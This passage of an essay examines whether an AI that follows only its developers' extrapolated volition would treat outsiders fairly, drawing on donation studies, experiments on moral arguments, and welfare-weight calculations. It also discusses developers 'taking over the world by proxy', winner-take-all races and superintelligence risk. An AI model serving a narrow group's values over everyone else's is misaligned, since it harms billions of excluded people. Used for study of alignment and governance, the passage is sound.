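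It also doesn't show how they weigh one stranger against another. To learn that, we need to know where the money goes. Large gifts are easier to interpret than Karim's $1,000, because a donor with $16 billion can use up the best opportunities in one cause, so it is reasonable to divide the money among causes.

Suppose Tessa has $16 billion to spend on health care, and the good each cause does is proportional to the logarithm of what she spends on it. She believes a given sum does ten times as much good in poor countries as in the United States, after allowing for waste. If she sends half the money abroad, she gives foreigners 0.1 times the weight she gives Americans. If she sends 80% abroad, the figure is 0.4. She would have to send about 91% abroad to weigh everyone equally. A donor who gives $8 billion to the global poor could therefore do more for them than nearly anyone in history while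 giving each of them a tenth of the weight she gives an American.

AI developers' gifts to AI safety, like those of effective altruists, would not show how the donor weighs Americans against foreigners, and they might also protect the value of the developers' shares. Gifts to reduce the suffering of farm animals show a wide moral circle, but they don't show how the donor makes that comparison either.

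### Who the evidence leaves out

Some Anthropic staff appear to care about impartial giving. Transformer reports that Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the researcher Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and guesses that dozens or hundreds of their colleagues have too. According to KSL, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students. Amodei has praised the Gates Foundation and the American government's AIDS programme for saving tens of millions of lives in the developing world.

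But these are a few people at one company, and we know about them because they spoke publicly. Early in 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. That is well under 1% of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the time of its IPO, though the staff was probably smaller during the conference. These numbers understate the movement's influence, since many sympathizers would not attend a particular conference, but they suggest that committed effective altruists are a minority at Anthropic and rarer at its competitors. Transformer has a stake in the subject too, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

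Anthropic's staff are also unlikely to be typical of AI developers. An employer that matches charitable gifts attracts people who want to give, and the company recruits partly by emphasizing its concern about AI's risks. Public pledges also leave out developers who intend to give nothing, since they have no reason to announce it.

Surveys can reach people who don't make announcements, but the questions may be too indirect to measure partiality. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. The researchers trusted international and scientific organizations much more than national militaries. But someone could trust the United Nations to regulate AI and still care far more about their own country.

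The founders, donors and employees discussed here do not represent developers at Chinese AI companies. China had one of the lowest average scores in the $1,000 survey, but a national average is a poor guide to what any particular engineer there would do.

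## What knowledge and reflection do to partiality

AI developers' gifts and pledges are evidence of how they weigh strangers now. An AI that followed their extrapolated volition would start from their present views and change them in three ways, each relevant to a different source of partiality.

More knowledge would correct false beliefs, such as the belief that a quarter of the American budget goes to foreign aid. Hearing more arguments would test people's belief that they have special obligations to relatives, friends or compatriots. Better self-knowledge would show people how uneven their empathy is, since many feel more for one child they can see than for thousands they only read about.

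Suppose that Uma, who works for an AI company, divides $10,000 between a charity for poor people at home and one for poor people abroad. She sends $1,000 abroad and thinks that both charities do equal good with a gift of the same size. By the method used for Karim's gift, she weighs a foreigner 0.11 times as much as a compatriot. Now suppose she changes in three steps:

| What changes | Relative weight on foreigners | Gift abroad |
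|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.11 | $1,000 |
| She learns that the foreign charity does ten times as much good | 0.11 | $5,263 |
| She notices that she pictures people at home more vividly, and stops letting this count | 0.5 | $8,333 |
| She gives up her belief that she owes compatriots more | 1 | $9,091 |

The new fact moves more of Uma's money than either of the other changes, but it leaves her relative weight at 0.11. An AI that acted on her better-informed wishes would still help one compatriot instead of eight foreigners with the same need.

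Knowledge and reflection should correct false beliefs, whatever a person's values. They should reduce uneven empathy only in people who come to see it as a fault. Belief in special obligations should last unless people meet an argument that defeats it. Philosophers who know the main arguments still disagree about these obligations, so some developers would probably keep believing in theirs, and belief in obligations to family seems more likely to last than belief in obligations to compatriots. No experiment can show what people would want if they knew much more and reflected much longer, but researchers have given people a fact, an argument or a thought exercise and observed what changed.

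### New facts

In "Your Place in the World" (2022), Dietmar Fehr, Johanna Mollerstrom and Ricardo Perez-Truglia interviewed a representative sample of Germans face to face over two years. Germans underestimated how high they stood in the world's income distribution. Learning their true rank did not change their support for policies to reduce global inequality.

This suggests that ignorance of their own wealth did not hold these Germans back. But people can know their rank without knowing how much good a euro would do for somebody in Malawi, or whether it would get there. By contrast, many Americans stopped thinking that their country spent too much on aid once they heard the true figure, because that opinion depended directly on their overestimate.

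People may also fail to take in the facts they are given. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) reports three experiments on gifts to a programme that gives cash to poor people. Participants who read the numerical results of an evaluation gave more than a control group. Vieira and colleagues then wrote two versions of the results, one in which the programme worked very well and one in which it barely helped. Average gifts were about the same, so participants seem not to have taken the size of the effect into account. A person with extrapolated knowledge would understand the difference, so short experiments probably underestimate how much full knowledge would change Uma's gift.

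### New arguments

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested an argument against favouring nearby people. It begins with Singer's drowning child. According to the argument, nearby children affect us more only because humans evolved in small groups that distrusted outsiders. The conclusion is that we don't have to act on this bias, so we should give some of our spare money to children in severe poverty.

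Lindauer and colleagues recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a highly rated charity working on global poverty. Some read the argument, some read about Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped, and some read both.

| What participants read | Average gift out of $100 |
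|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| Aisha's story | $45.51 |
| The story, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then the story | $47.40 |

The four appeals did not differ clearly from one another. The argument raised gifts by about $6, but the evidence for this is fairly weak because the result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. Participants who read the argument felt no closer to children in severe poverty, and no more responsible for them, than the control group did, so they may have given more without coming to weigh distant children differently.

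Schwitzgebel, who studied the behaviour of ethics professors, had tried several times with colleagues to write arguments that increased donations, and failed. He and the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman then offered a prize for one that worked. *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes two rounds of testing. In the first, about 2,500 people each read one of 20 entries. In the second, about 335 people read each of the five best entries, and 471 read part of a school physics text. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of a $10 bonus and could donate some of it. The average gift was $3.32 to $3.98 for the five arguments and $2.58 for the physics text.

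Singer and Lindauer wrote the winning argument. They write that $25 can prevent someone in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight. Most people, they say, would pay $25,000 or more if they could. That is a thousand times the cost of the treatment, and they argue that our own child's suffering can't be a thousand times as important as a poor child's abroad.

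The argument therefore requires a relative weight of only 0.001. A father could accept it fully and still weigh his son 900 times as heavily as a child abroad. The argument probably persuades people partly because it leaves their partiality almost unchanged.

Schwitzgebel and his colleagues later tested all 90 entries on about 9,000 people and compared arguments with and without certain features. Schwitzgebel's *what types of argument convince people* (2024) gives the early results, including these:

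| Feature | Arguments with it | Average gift with it | Average gift without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to equality | 4 | $3.99 | $3.39 |
| Mentions human evolutionary history | 5 | $3.93 | $3.39 |
| Extends concern from a near case to a distant one | 6 | $3.85 | $3.38 |
| Appeals to luck, such as where one was born | 14 | $3.43 | $3.41 |

The arguments in the third row follow a method that Schwitzgebel finds in the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. People notice their feelings for a child about to fall into a well, or for their own parents, and then notice that distant children and other people's parents are similar. If reflection works like this, a person could come to care more about strangers without caring less about their family.

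But each of the first three rows depends on a handful of arguments, and most arguments had several features. The best argument, adapted from one that Lindauer and colleagues had tested, raised $4.88 and had eight of the ten features that seemed to help most. It could account for much of the gap in any row that includes it.

Stories may also raise donations more reliably than arguments do. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) report four experiments in which a story about a child whom donations had helped increased giving in every version they tried, while arguments did so only in some.

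In all these donation experiments, participants chose between giving money to a stranger and keeping it, so a larger gift could mean that they had become less selfish, less partial or both. To isolate partiality, researchers would have to ask participants to divide money between a friend and a stranger before and after they read the argument.

Arguments can also change what people do outside an online survey. For "Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?" (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Both groups read an article and held a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share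 of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the others.

This is better evidence of a real change than a gift from an imagined bonus, and it concerns beings near the edge of most people's moral circles. But a student gives up very little by eating a vegetarian lunch, and nobody close to the student loses anything.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

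Another way to make people more impartial is to have them ignore their own position. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it.

For example, suppose a gift can restore the sight of either one compatriot or two foreigners. Wanda prefers to help the compatriot. Behind the veil, she has an equal chance of being any of the three. Her chance of seeing again is two in three if the gift goes to the foreigners and one in three if it goes to the compatriot, so she would choose the foreigners even if she cared only about herself.

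Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether reasoning behind a veil of ignorance affects people's later choices. In seven experiments with over 6,000 participants, people who had done this exercise more often chose the option that did more good overall. The choices included a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues conclude that impartial thinking caused the change, since neither practice with probabilities nor ordinary perspective-taking could explain it.

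The exercise can also overcome self-interest. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked 414 people and then another 1,276 whether hospitals short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants usually opposed this, but supported it after considering what they would prefer if they didn't know their own age.

These are the most encouraging results for anybody who hopes that reflection makes people impartial. But the veil of ignorance takes knowledge away, while extrapolation adds it. An extrapolated mother would know which child was hers, and she would decide as if she didn't only if she came to think she should. Someone who believes that relationships create obligations could object that the veil hides the facts that matter. People also don't always find the veil persuasive. In the test of all 90 arguments, the eight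 that used a veil of ignorance or a similar exercise raised about 14 cents less than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers could instead build the veil of ignorance into an AI's goals. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes a proposal to select the principles that govern AI from behind the veil, so that nobody can choose principles that favour themselves. The procedure would then protect outsiders, whatever the developers' extrapolated volition turned out to be.

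### Seeing one's own uneven empathy

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic came closest to testing self-knowledge, in "Sympathy and Callousness" (2007). They paid people $5 to answer a questionnaire, then gave them a letter asking for a donation. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, and others gave statistics about millions of hungry people. In one experiment, with about 120 students, half first read that people tend to give more to a single identified victim than to victims described only by statistics.

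| | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the bias | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Told about the bias | $1.36 | $1.26 |

Students who learned about the bias almost stopped showing it, because they gave less to Rokia and no more to the millions.

This matters for extrapolation because people can become impartial either by caring more about strangers or by caring less about those close to them. When Bruno raised his weight on the stranger to match his weight on his friend, the stranger's share of his $1,000 rose from $167 to $250. If he had instead lowered his weight on his friend to match his weight on the stranger, the stranger's share would have risen only to $188.

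Self-knowledge may not make people impartial. Arbital gives the example of somebody who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes they want this out of the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of all their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Few people would defend this feeling, or Fred's hatred of Steve, once they saw it, but many would still defend their love for a sister.

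Suppose that Viktor and Yasmin each learn that they would save their own sister instead of five strangers, and that they would do so out of affection rather than principle. Viktor is dismayed and wishes he were less biased. Yasmin thinks this is simply what it means to love a sister. They have learned the same thing about themselves, but extrapolation would weaken Viktor's partiality and leave Yasmin's as it was. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this difference, because the AI would ask whether a person wants each of their desires included before it works out their volition.

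More people are probably like Yasmin about their families, since respondents to the $1,000 survey gave the closer person nearly as much when asked what was morally right. But they may well react as Viktor does to other kinds of uneven empathy. Hardly anyone defends the idea that a child matters less because there is no photograph of her, and Nagel and Waldmann found that distance alone did not affect how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help. Extrapolation is therefore likely to weaken people's tendency to favor those who are visible or nearby much more than their tendency to favor family and friends.

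### Minutes and decades

Yudkowsky describes an idealized extrapolation as giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. By comparison, the longest intervention in the experiments described here was an article, a video and a 50-minute discussion.

More reflection would not necessarily increase the effect. Participants who read an argument for giving saw only one side of the debate, whereas extrapolated people would also consider the best replies. In the test of the 90 arguments, those that stated and answered objections brought in slightly less than the others ($3.29 versus $3.45), possibly because mentioning objections makes people take them more seriously.

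The effects may also wear off. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's results, a philosophy teacher wrote that several of his students began giving to charity after reading Singer's article, but those he followed up with had stopped after the semester ended. This is an anecdote, but none of the donation experiments followed participants long enough to contradict it.

Extrapolated volition concerns what people would want, including what they would want to be like, rather than what they do. Ethics professors have reflected for decades, and those who gave anything reported giving 3.7% of their income, against 3.6% for professors outside philosophy. But an ethicist who gives 3.7% and thinks she ought to give 10% would count as wanting to give 10%, so the professors' opinions are better evidence than their donations. The opinions of people who chose to study ethics may still differ from those that others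 would reach on reflection.

Reflection could also lead similar people to different conclusions. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on a decision they have not yet made about what kind of person to be. If reading Singer first would make Uma impartial but reading Scheffler first would leave her partial, she has no single extrapolated view of strangers. The AI's designers would have to decide what it does in such cases.

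### Growing up together

Yudkowsky's definition of humanity's extrapolated volition includes what we would wish if we "had grown up farther together". He says the AI should model how people would influence each other, because people become kinder partly through others. It should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". He also includes other people when he applies the idea to himself, writing "together with humanity".

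If the extrapolation base consisted of just the 200 people who built the AI, they would grow up only with each other. A refugee who thought their plans neglected her would not be there to say so. The developers would know every fact about her life, including what she would object to, but they would not have to answer her.

Growing up together could also make the developers more partial toward one another. Suppose a colleague moves from 60th to 10th on Uma's list of the people closest to her. On the curve for Chinese participants who grew up in cities, the amount she would give up for him rises from about $14 to $43. There is no comparable increase for people outside the group. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, students also developed a bias toward people from their own city and university as they played.

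Combining the wishes of a small group also removes a safeguard. Yudkowsky expects hatreds to cancel out when an AI combines everyone's wishes, because some Israelis' hatred of Palestinians offsets some Palestinians' hatred of Israelis, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Milder favouritism might cancel in the same way. If everybody on Earth wants their own country to come first, no country's claim prevails. But if most of the 200 developers come from one country, their shared preference for it adds up and hardly anyone opposes it.

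The developers would not be entirely cut off. They have relatives and friends outside the company, and some come from poor countries. Yudkowsky also says that a volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so if developers wanted to grow up with the rest of humanity, the AI could model that. Outsiders would then influence the developers' views without having a vote, but only if the developers already wanted to hear from them. Arbital lists three directions for extrapolating an individual, and none of them mentions other people, so an AI built on that list alone might model each developer reflecting in isolation.

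## The argument that caring developers would be enough

Suppose that 200 people build an AI far more capable than any human and have it follow only their own extrapolated volition. If they care about everybody, they might expect everybody else to do well too. Their argument would go roughly like this:

1. The developers give every person's welfare some weight.
2. That weight is nearly equal for everyone, or its size doesn't matter because the AI will produce so much.
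3. Extrapolation won't lower the weight.
4. So outsiders will fare as well as they would if the AI extrapolated everyone.

Most developers probably give nearly everybody some weight. In the $1,000 survey, only about 6% of respondents gave the closer person all the money in every question. If developers were similar, about 12 of the 200 would do the same, and the AI would still act on the concern of the other 188. Hostility would do more damage than indifference, especially if the whole group shared it.

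There is much less reason to think that the weight is nearly equal. The average split in the survey implies a weight of 0.6, and even people who had given a kidney to a stranger were less generous to a near stranger than to the person closest to them. Pledges show that some AI developers are very generous, but not how they weigh one stranger against another. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the size of the weight doesn't matter.

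Extrapolation could raise the weight developers give strangers, or lower it if new arguments convinced some of them that they owe their friends or compatriots more than they had thought. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in February 2026 that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection. He also thinks that a small group with total power would reflect less well, because people tend to improve their values by dealing with others. He was thinking partly of dictators such as Stalin. A group of 200 engineers would be very different from Stalin, but they would also have nobody to answer to.

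### When the size of the weight doesn't matter

With logarithmic welfare, the best shares are proportional to the weights, as they were for Bruno. Suppose the developers give a weight of 1 to each of I insiders and a weight of α to each of O outsiders. An outsider's share, as a fraction of what they would get if the AI divided everything equally, is then:

α(I + O) / (I + αO)

If αO is much larger than I, this fraction is close to 1. Outsiders can therefore get almost an equal share even when α is tiny, as long as they greatly outnumber the insiders.

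The lowest weight that Kopczuk and colleagues calculated from American aid was 1/2000, which partly reflects doubts about whether aid reaches its recipients. Their figure for the average foreigner was 0.16. The table applies these weights and the survey's 0.6 to a world in which AI produces $1 million a year for each of 8.24 billion people and all the developers have the same insiders.

| Insiders | Weight on everyone else | Insiders' share of the total | Each insider gets | Each outsider gets |
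|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 close people | 1/2000 | 0.004% | $2 billion | $999,960 |
| 340 million compatriots | 1/2000 | 99% | $24 million | $12,000 |
| 340 million compatriots | 0.16 | 21% | $5.1 million | $820,000 |
| 340 million compatriots | 0.6 | 7% | $1.6 million | $970,000 |

If the developers favour only 150 people, each of those people becomes a billionaire and everyone else loses about $40 a year. The result is much the same if each of the 200 developers favours a different 150 people, since those 30,000 people together would get only about 0.004% of the total. Selfishness would also do little harm. The Anthropic co-founders' pledges implied that they gave a poor stranger 0.000006 times the weight they gave themselves. If the developers gave everyone else that weight, the 200 of them would together take about 0.002% of the total.

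The same weight of 1/2000 is much worse for outsiders when the insiders are a whole country, because foreigners then share only about 1% of the total. A foreigner who now lives on $1,000 a year would still become 12 times as rich, but one who lives on $40,000 would become poorer unless the AI left people's existing property alone.

At a weight of 0.6, compatriots, who are 4% of the population, get about 7% of the total, and each foreigner gets only 3% less than an equal share. So the argument nearly succeeds if developers are about as partial as the average survey respondent and welfare is logarithmic.

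The result depends heavily on the logarithm. With the more general curve, where γ sets how quickly extra dollars lose value, shares are proportional to the weight raised to the power 1/γ. When γ is small, the AI has less reason to move on from the people whom the developers weigh most. In the case of the 150 close people and a weight of 1/2000 on everyone else, the 150 get:

| γ | Share of the total going to the 150 |
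|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00008% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.25 | more than 99.99% |

### What the world should contain

The calculations above assume that developers care only about how well each person lives. In a comment on Arbital's entry, one reader grants that growth would largely end conflict between people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and those preferences compete for the resources needed to satisfy them.

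Suppose Zofia, one of the developers, wants people who share her culture to settle distant galaxies. Each further galaxy matters to her as much as the last, so her preference is linear. She values a galaxy settled by another culture 0.9 times as much. If her welfare function were logarithmic, she would give the other culture 47% of the galaxies. With a linear preference she gives it none, because each galaxy she handed over would be worth 0.9 to her instead of 1.

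Zofia may also care how well everyone on Earth lives. Suppose she would spend $100,000 a year on her own living standard before she preferred to spend the next dollar on galaxies. If the value of a person's living standard is logarithmic in spending, she would give $60,000 a year to each person she weighs at 0.6, and $50 a year to each person she weighs at 1/2000. These amounts don't depend on how much the AI produces, so if output rose from $1 million to $1 billion per person, every extra dollar would go to galaxies.

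*Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that very rich people with linear preferences would probably spend most of their money on them, since their other wants would soon be satisfied. Its authors are very unsure what preferences people will have after the transition. Today, people tend to give a fairly fixed fraction of their money to causes they share with others, however much good it does. If they still did so after the transition, outsiders would share in any growth.

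Being impartial would not protect developers from this problem. A utilitarian who thinks that two happy lives are twice as good as one has a linear preference and may want to fill the galaxies with the happiest lives possible, but others would disagree about which lives those are. According to *convergence and compromise*, theories that define wellbeing as pleasure and theories that define it as getting what one wants agree today that good health is usually good for people. The essay's concern is that as technology improves, a life designed for maximum pleasure will look less like one designed to satisfy someone's preferences. Developers who aimed for lives of maximum pleasure could give an outsider as much weight as themselves and still create a future that the outsider would reject.

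### Paying for things together

People who care only slightly about others might still do a great deal for them if they acted together. The blog post *moral public goods* imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. A noble who gives away one coin values the peasant's gain at only a hundredth of his own loss, so he gives nothing. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, each loses one coin and the peasants gain a thousand. Each noble values that gain at ten times his loss, so they all prefer the tax.

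A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to provide alone. Forethought gives an example with a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. They value a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and care nothing for anyone else's simulations. Acting separately, they all choose the simulations. If they all agree to create the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

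The gain from pooling resources depends on how many people take part. Suppose that each of the 200 developers values a flourishing future for all humanity a thousandth as much as their own projects. If they pool their resources, each gets 200 times as much of that future as they would alone, but this is worth only 0.2 times what they gave up, so they keep to their own projects. Eight billion people with the same preferences would gain far more than they gave up. A base limited to contributors could therefore neglect something that every contributor wanted.

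The pooling also needs enforcement, because each person would rather keep their galaxy while everyone else contributes theirs. Forethought examined contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If everybody must sign, a single refusal ruins the deal, but if 90% is enough, people may refuse in the hope of being among the 10% who don't contribute. The paper favours governments that can tax people for goods they vote for. An AI that acted on the combined wishes of everyone in its base could perhaps do the same, since it wouldn't need each person to contribute separately.

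Pooling does not always help strangers. If a nationalist values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone, he would rather join a billion fellow nationalists than ten billion people of all nations. Spreading power widely can also reduce spending on shared goods if each person has many private wants to satisfy first.

Forethought also describes how a small group might have the same incentive as a large one. If the universe is vast, it may contain many beings who reason as the developers do. If the developers funded something that all those beings value, their choice would be evidence that the others had probably funded it too. This gives them an incentive only if they accept a theory of decision-making on which such evidence is a reason to act, and philosophers disagree about that.

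### When everyone is in the base

If the base includes everyone, people's partiality partly cancels because everyone is somebody's compatriot. Suppose that each person gives a weight of 1 to compatriots and 0.6 to foreigners. In a world of N people, a citizen of a country with n people receives a total weight of:

n + 0.6(N − n) = 0.6N + 0.4n

Only the second term depends on the country:

| Country | Total weight on each citizen | Compared with the smallest country |
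|---|---|---|
| India, 1.46 billion people | 5.53 billion | 12% more |
| United States, 340 million people | 5.08 billion | 3% more |
| A country of 1 million people | 4.94 billion | – |

If the base consisted only of developers and they were all American, an American would get 67% more weight than anyone else. If the base included everyone, the largest gap would be about 12%, and it would depend only on how many compatriots a person has.

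Partiality toward friends and family cancels out even more completely. If everyone has 150 close people and gives everyone else 1/2000 as much weight, each person receives the same total weight. Someone with no friends or family would receive only about 0.004% less.

National partiality cancels out much less well when it is strong. If everyone weighed foreigners at 1/2000 and the AI added up the weights, each Indian would receive about 290 times as much weight as a citizen of the country of one million. The gap would shrink to roughly four times if the AI instead gave every person an equal share of resources to divide as they wished, because about a fifth of the small country's share would stay there, compared with nearly all of India's. If people weighed foreigners at 0.6, the choice between these methods would hardly matter.

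Including everyone also means including people who want others to suffer. Arbital's entry originally pointed to a method in which representatives of different views negotiate over what the AI should do. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing that this method can go badly wrong if the AI picks one person at random to rule whenever the negotiation fails.

Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the negotiation failed and a ruler were chosen at random, the expected value for the other 99% would be at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off giving the 1% control of all the resources in return for a promise not to harm anyone. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use a random ruler as the fallback. One advantage of a small base is that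 a group of 200 developers might include nobody like this, but anyone like this in the group would have a much larger share of the vote than in a large base.

### Whether to leave the choice to the developers' volition

Arbital discusses a different argument for including only the contributors, which starts from whether to include other mammals. If humans ought to take animals' wishes into account, human extrapolated volitions will choose to do so. Including animals from the start would be permanent even if it were a mistake, and animals might turn out to want something dreadful. The same reasoning seems to apply to other people. If the developers ought to consult humanity, their own volitions will choose to, and in the meantime the developers can care about outsiders' welfare without giving them a vote.

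This argument depends on the developers being people who would come to want everyone included, even if they don't weigh everyone equally now. If they aren't such people, it gives outsiders no protection. Suppose that half the developers would conclude on reflection that everybody deserves a vote, and the other half would conclude that they know best. What happened to outsiders would then depend on how the AI settled a disagreement they had no part in.

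Arbital's reply is mostly about fairness. Other people, unlike other mammals, may be sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they may get angry at anyone who seems to be taking over the world. A developer can also care about people and still treat them unfairly. If he has the AI give everyone a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are wonderful, he isn't selfish, but he is being a jerk to everybody who doesn't want one.

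In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky made a similar point by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to extrapolate everyone's volition, so he thought he should do the same. He also rejected extrapolating only the volition of unusually wise and kind people, because programmers who define wisdom and kindness are "taking over the world by proxy".

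The commenter on Arbital doubts that one vote for every living person is an obvious compromise. Somebody rich might propose votes in proportion to current influence, and somebody old-fashioned might include everyone who has ever lived. Equal votes would also take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which seems a poor way to prevent conflict with them. But counting only contributors would take influence away from billions of people, so this objection does more to weaken the claim that equal votes would keep the peace than to support letting developers decide.

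Extrapolating only the contributors' values could also encourage a dangerous race. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if built with current methods. In the online supplement *Aligned to whom?*, they call for a halt to development and treat the question of whose values to use as a distraction for now. If humanity could one day build such an AI safely, they would extrapolate the values of all living humans, since people who disagree about much else could accept this. They warn against any proposal that would let the winner take all.

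The abundance calculations give an idea of how much people would gain if their own country's developers finished first. With a weight of 1/2000 on foreigners, a person gets $24 million a year if their own country's developers finish first and $12,000 if another country's do. With a weight of 0.6, they get $1.6 million and $970,000 in the same two cases, so there is much less reason to race. With everybody in the base, it makes no difference who finishes first.

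Developers may still fear what everyone else would choose. Arbital imagines that 90% of humanity would turn out, even after extrapolation, to be happy for people to create artificial beings with feelings and enslave them. The artificial beings would have no vote, and a base of all living humans would not protect them. The entry therefore proposes the following procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, ignoring any worries people have about the check that follows.
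2. It extrapolates the contributors' volition, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks only whether the result is acceptable. The contributors can't amend it, and they can't reject it merely because they expect to prefer the fallback.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they held power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

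This gives developers a choice between at most three outcomes, so they can do little for the people they favour. They can't, for example, add a clause that gives their compatriots more. This restriction follows a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2004 about what programmers may do with a running AI: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not."

The procedure doesn't remove partiality from everyone else's wishes. A person who weighs foreigners at 0.01 still cares about them slightly and might well pass the filter in step 3. The procedure also protects the artificial beings only if the contributors care about them more than the rest of humanity does, so it works best if developers' moral circles are unusually wide.
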